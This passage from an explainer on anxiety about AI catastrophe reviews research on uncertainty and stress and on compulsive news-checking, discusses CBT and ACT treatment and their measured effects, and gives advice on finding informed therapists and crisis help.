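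De Berker's team distinguished three kinds of uncertainty, using football as an example. A good team can lose to a lucky shot, and no amount of knowledge removes that chance. Early in the season, fans also don't know how good the team is. And if the club keeps sacking its managers, the team may soon get better or worse. In the experiment, uncertainty from pure chance predicted stress better than uncertainty about the odds or about how fast they were changing. But it was the best explanation for only about two in five volunteers, so people may differ in what they find stressful.

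We can't simply apply this curve to the risk from AI. The formula gives the same uncertainty for someone who is 99.9% sure of extinction and someone who is 99.9% sure of survival, but nobody would expect them to feel the same. The formula works in the experiment because every shock was about equally bad and soon over. de Berker and colleagues don't claim that lasting stress works the same way as the brief stress they measured.

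The volunteers also saw what was under the rock each time. Those whose stress followed the uncertainty most closely tended to guess better, which suggests that stress helps people learn about a danger. But a person who fears extinction can stay alert for years without finding out whether their guess was right.

The content writer's problem was mainly that she didn't know the odds, because the experts disagreed. When a danger can happen only once, not knowing the odds is hard to separate from pure chance. If she equally trusted one expert who said 1% and another who said 99%, her own estimate would be 50%, the most stressful probability in the experiment.

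### Intolerance of uncertainty

Some people are much more distressed than others by uncertainty itself, whatever the odds. Psychologists call this intolerance of uncertainty and measure it with questionnaires. *Transdiagnostic factors in symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress* describes a prospective part, which is a desire to know what will happen, and an inhibitory part, which is being unable to act without knowing. The content writer's month of searching resembles the prospective part and her paralysis resembles the inhibitory part, although many people might react that way to learning that AI could kill them.

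*The impact of methodological and measurement factors on transdiagnostic associations* (2019) combined 181 studies of 52,402 participants. It found a correlation of 0.51 between intolerance of uncertainty and symptoms of seven kinds of disorder, including generalised anxiety, depression and eating disorders. Differences in intolerance of uncertainty therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in symptoms. The link with worry seems especially strong. *From Uncertainty to Anxiety* describes a study of people without a diagnosis, in which intolerance of uncertainty was strongly related to worry, moderately related to obsessions and compulsions, and only weakly related to sensations of panic.

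*Intolerance of Uncertainty, Anxiety, and Worry in Children and Adolescents*, a review by Osmanagaoglu, Creswell and Dodd, also found a strong link between intolerance of uncertainty and worry, but most of the studies it covered used only questionnaires, given once. A correlation like this doesn't show that intolerance of uncertainty makes people worry. Worrying a lot might make people less able to stand uncertainty.

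Studies that follow people over time find a much weaker effect. *Intolerance of uncertainty as a prospective predictor of generalized anxiety and depression* surveyed adolescents three times over a year. Among adolescents who began with similar symptoms, those who scored one standard deviation higher on intolerance of uncertainty had anxiety scores only 0.08 standard deviations higher a year later.

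According to *Dispositional factors in the explanation of symptoms of depression, anxiety, health anxiety*, facing an imminent threat strengthens the effect of intolerance of uncertainty on worry, though not on how anxious people feel at that moment. This might help explain why some people worry much more after a warning like Coxon's while others soon forget it. It also means that two people who put the same probability on catastrophe can suffer very differently, so treatment may help someone even if their estimate stays the same.

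### How checking keeps the fear going

Many frightened people try to deal with uncertainty by following the news. Rodriguez suggested in her interview with Greenberg that watching a danger approach can feel safer than looking away. The habit can then sustain itself:

1. A person sees an alarming headline about AI and feels anxious.
2. They look for more information, and feel some relief because they are keeping watch or have found a milder forecast.
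3. They come to rely on checking whenever they feel anxious.
4. Checking more often exposes them to more alarming headlines.

Greenberg told 80,000 Hours about a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. People usually become less afraid of something by doing it repeatedly, but this friend hasn't. He constantly checks the weather before a flight, and if the forecast is doubtful he cancels or travels another way. Every safe landing teaches him only that flying is safe if he checks constantly and the weather is perfect.

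Someone who reads every new post about AI may be making the same mistake. When nothing terrible happens that day, they learn only that they got through a day of keeping watch. They may also assume that so much exposure is toughening them up. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, checking the news only reminds people of a danger they already knew about.

He points out that people often open social media to relax and then find something else to worry about. He recommends replacing social media with another activity that meets the same need, such as a walk or a call with a friend. Useful work won't help, because the person still needs to rest.

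### When the danger may be real

Rodriguez saw an obvious problem with the comparison, which is that flying really is safe. A fearful flyer who stops checking the weather will eventually learn this, but someone who stops checking AI news can't learn that AI is safe, because a year without a catastrophe is little evidence about the next ten.

But they can learn that checking wasn't protecting them. Reading about a new model at midnight doesn't make the model less dangerous. Some people need to keep up with AI for their jobs, and Greenberg suggests they choose a few good sources and a regular way of following them. Once they trust that this system covers what matters, they don't need to check the news the rest of the time. He gets his general news from a service that sends him one story a day.

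A common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is also harder to use when the danger may be real. CBT teaches people to notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep them distressed. In this exercise, a client lists the evidence for and against a distressing belief, such as that a friend who hasn't answered a text has stopped liking them. Usually the evidence for the belief is weak, and the client feels better.

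A client who fears AI may have read far more about it than the therapist has. They can list the evidence on both sides and still conclude that the danger is serious, as many informed people do. If the therapist keeps challenging that conclusion, the session becomes a debate about AI that the therapist is likely to lose, and the client leaves feeling misunderstood. Whestler, a forum user who was having "a particularly bad time", asked whether therapy had helped anyone with thoughts of AI doom. They had tried two sessions with a therapist and got "nothing but blank looks".

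The exercise can still correct errors. A client may have read a survey's estimate of the chance of disempowerment as the chance of being killed, or may be certain that everyone will die. Greenberg says anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident. But correcting these errors might only lower a client's estimate from 100% to 30%, which is still frightening.

### What therapists can do instead

A therapist can work on a client's worry without debating how likely an AI catastrophe is. Together they might examine beliefs such as "if I stop worrying, I'm being irresponsible" or "I couldn't cope with not knowing", which the client can test in daily life.

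For example, someone who checks AI news 20 times a day could check it only once a day, at six in the evening, for a week. They would first write down what they expect to happen, perhaps that they will miss something they needed to act on, or that their anxiety will keep rising until they look. At the end of the week, they would compare these predictions with what happened. They could also practise on smaller uncertainties, such as sending an email without rereading it or choosing a restaurant without looking at reviews.

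Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) starts from the idea that people can live well without first getting rid of a fear. Jo describes how a client learns to put some distance between themselves and a thought. Instead of "AI will kill my children", they practise saying, "I'm having the thought that AI will kill my children." This makes it easier to notice the thought without immediately searching for news, while accepting that it might be true. The client also practises observing fear in the body without reacting to it, and chooses something worth doing that day even if the fear stays.

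Greenberg illustrates how someone can accept a threat without giving up, using the example of a patient who will probably die within a year but has some chance of surviving with the right treatment. He thinks a healthy attitude would be to accept that death is possible and still do everything that might prevent it. A patient in denial might skip the treatment, and would have to keep fighting off the thought of dying.

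Some people, like Rodriguez, are wary of feeling calmer. Greenberg points out to them that even grief comes in waves. A few days after losing someone they love, a person may eat breakfast without thinking about the death, though they haven't stopped caring, and be overwhelmed by sadness that afternoon.

Hannah Boettcher, a therapist who spoke to 80,000 Hours about the pressures of trying to do good, applies acceptance to decisions. People have limited time and incomplete information, so sometimes no choice will fully satisfy them. She advises them to admit that this hurts and then act, because otherwise they would stall forever. This is practical advice for someone who struggles mainly with paralysis.

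### How well these treatments work

Boettcher puts the average effect of psychotherapy at about 0.8 standard deviations compared with no treatment. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who has had therapy does better than about 79% of people who haven't. She also says that the type of therapy makes little difference, and that results depend more on whether clients trust their therapist, feel understood and expect treatment to help.

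The most relevant trials treated people with generalised anxiety disorder, whose main symptom is persistent worry that is hard to control. *The impact of psychological treatment on intolerance of uncertainty* (2023) combined 26 studies with 1,199 participants. The table shows how much their scores improved from baseline, in standard deviations.

| Measure | By the end of treatment | By a later follow-up |
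|---|---|---|
| Intolerance of uncertainty | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| Worry | 1.32 | 1.45 |
| Anxiety | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| Depression | 0.96 | 1.00 |

These improvements were large and lasting. The treatment caused only part of them, because people often seek help when they feel worst and some would have improved anyway. But the analysis also found a large effect of 1.35 on intolerance of uncertainty when it compared treated people with control groups.

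By the end of treatment, CBT that targeted intolerance of uncertainty throughout had reduced worry more than general CBT, but this advantage had disappeared by the follow-up. Someone who can find only a general CBT therapist therefore has little reason to wait for a specialist. The case for ACT here rests more on Boettcher's general point that different therapies produce similar results.

Nobody seems to have tested any of these treatments on people who fear an AI catastrophe. Jo says studies of treatment for any kind of AI anxiety are limited. *AI and Existential Dread* (Edgington and Nelson, 2026) recommends treating teenagers distressed by AI with ACT and narrative therapy, in which people rework the story they tell about their lives. It gives no trial results for either.

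The results may carry over to fear of AI, because people with generalised anxiety disorder often worry about real dangers too, such as a parent's illness, and a therapist doesn't have to prove that the parent will recover. But a parent's illness eventually ends, and friends usually sympathise. Fear of AI may last for decades, and the people around the sufferer may think it is ridiculous. A trial could record each person's p(doom), worry and sleep to show whether people can suffer less without changing their minds about the danger.

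### What the psychiatric review recommends

Jo's review covers every kind of AI anxiety, so some of its advice suits fear of extinction better than the rest. The advice on news fits well: Jo recommends that patients choose a few reliable sources, limit the time they spend on them, and avoid searching before bed or when already anxious. Jo also recommends blocking AI news after a certain hour and regularly spending time away from screens, preferably with other people.

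Jo suggests that patients who avoid AI can gradually start using it, beginning with simple tasks such as summarising a document. This could help someone who is afraid of falling behind at work, but it would do little for someone who uses a chatbot every day and fears what its successors might do. Jo also recommends learning how AI works, because people who know more about it tend to be less anxious. That may not hold for fear of extinction, since Marks reported that Anthropic's more senior employees are generally more worried.

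Jo warns about using chatbots for reassurance. A frightened person can ask one at any hour whether humanity will survive, and ask again ten minutes later, which is another form of checking. Jo wants clinicians to find out whether patients are using AI this way, and whether it is replacing friends, family or treatment.

Blashki (2026), a doctor, gives similar advice about news in *‘I think I have AI anxiety’*. He says worries usually ease once they become specific and people can act on them, so he asks patients to name what bothers them about AI. This works better for a worry about privacy, which a patient can reduce by changing some settings, than for a fear of extinction, which a patient can name easily but can't do much about.

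### Finding someone who understands

The psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety sees several problems that need different kinds of help. One client, a scientist at an AI lab, constantly checks posts by well-known people in the field and has no one nearby to talk to about it. Cutting down on news might help him, but he also needs company. A student who works on AI safety all the time burns out, then becomes depressed because he can't work. Giving him more ways to contribute would probably make him worse. A computer scientist finds the arguments for the danger convincing but loses confidence when respected colleagues dismiss them. She may need to accept that experts will go on disagreeing. These cases come from one therapist, so they don't show how common each problem is.

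Friends and family can help even if they don't share the fear. In Greenberg's survey, people who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends and family were particularly likely to say it was the remedy that helped most. Greenberg advises people to talk about how they feel and avoid arguing over whether AI is dangerous. Even the content writer's friends might have sympathised if she had told them how frightened she was.

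Another option is a peer-guided group, in which people with a similar problem work through exercises together, led by one of the members instead of a clinician. Jo includes group therapy and peer support among the ways to reduce isolation. In such a group, people can talk without having to explain AI risk from the beginning, and it usually costs less than therapy. But members could frighten one another by swapping news and forecasts, so it makes sense to keep those out of meetings. A group can't replace treatment for someone who is seriously ill.

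Forum members who replied to Whestler suggested finding a therapist from the AI safety community. Another pointed out that less competent therapists tend to have more free appointments, so one bad experience is weak evidence about therapy in general. Whestler had ruled out many preferred therapists because they had no free appointments. A therapist from the community will understand the fear sooner, but one who shares it may find it harder to notice when a client's worry has become excessive.

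Some clinicians are trying to make informed therapists easier to find. *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers* (Ramaiz, 2026) announced the Frontier Therapist Network, which plans to give licensed clinicians two free online classes in January 2027. Ramaiz, a clinician, will list those who complete the training in a public directory and hopes to train a new group every month. The network is looking mainly for therapists in California, New York and London.

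Two classes can teach a therapist what alignment and timelines are, so clients won't have to spend their first sessions explaining their work. Feeling understood helps make therapy effective, so this could improve results, though nobody has tested it yet. A listing in the directory will show that a therapist took the classes, but not that they are good at treating anxiety. Before booking, someone who lives elsewhere could ask any therapist how they treat worry about things nobody can be sure of, and whether they could work with a client without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

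### When to get professional help

Worrying about AI is not an illness. Alvord, a psychologist quoted in Scientific American's *‘AI Anxiety’ Is on the Rise*, says some anxiety helps motivate people but too much paralyses them. A person who feels uneasy after reading the news but still sleeps normally and goes to work probably doesn't need treatment.

Fear that lasts for weeks or gets in the way of ordinary life is a good reason to see a doctor or therapist. The signs include sleeping badly, struggling at work or school, avoiding people and being unable to stop checking the news. People don't have to meet the criteria for a disorder before asking for help. Several of Greenberg's respondents advised newcomers to act on early signs, such as waking up stressed every day, rather than wait until they burn out. A doctor can also look for other causes of the symptoms and discuss whether medication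 might help.

Someone who fears what AI might do in the future is in a different situation from someone who is convinced that an AI is already controlling their thoughts or sending them secret messages. The second person may be losing touch with reality and needs prompt medical attention. Arguing with them about AI is unlikely to help.

Anyone who is thinking about suicide should get help straight away, without first having to decide whether their fear about AI is justified. People in the United States can call or text 988 at any hour, people in the UK and Ireland can call Samaritans on 116 123, and people in Australia can call Lifeline on 13 11 14. Anyone in immediate danger should call the emergency services. Someone who is worried about a friend can ask them directly whether they are thinking about suicide, and can stay with them while they get help. Asking does not put the idea in their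 head.
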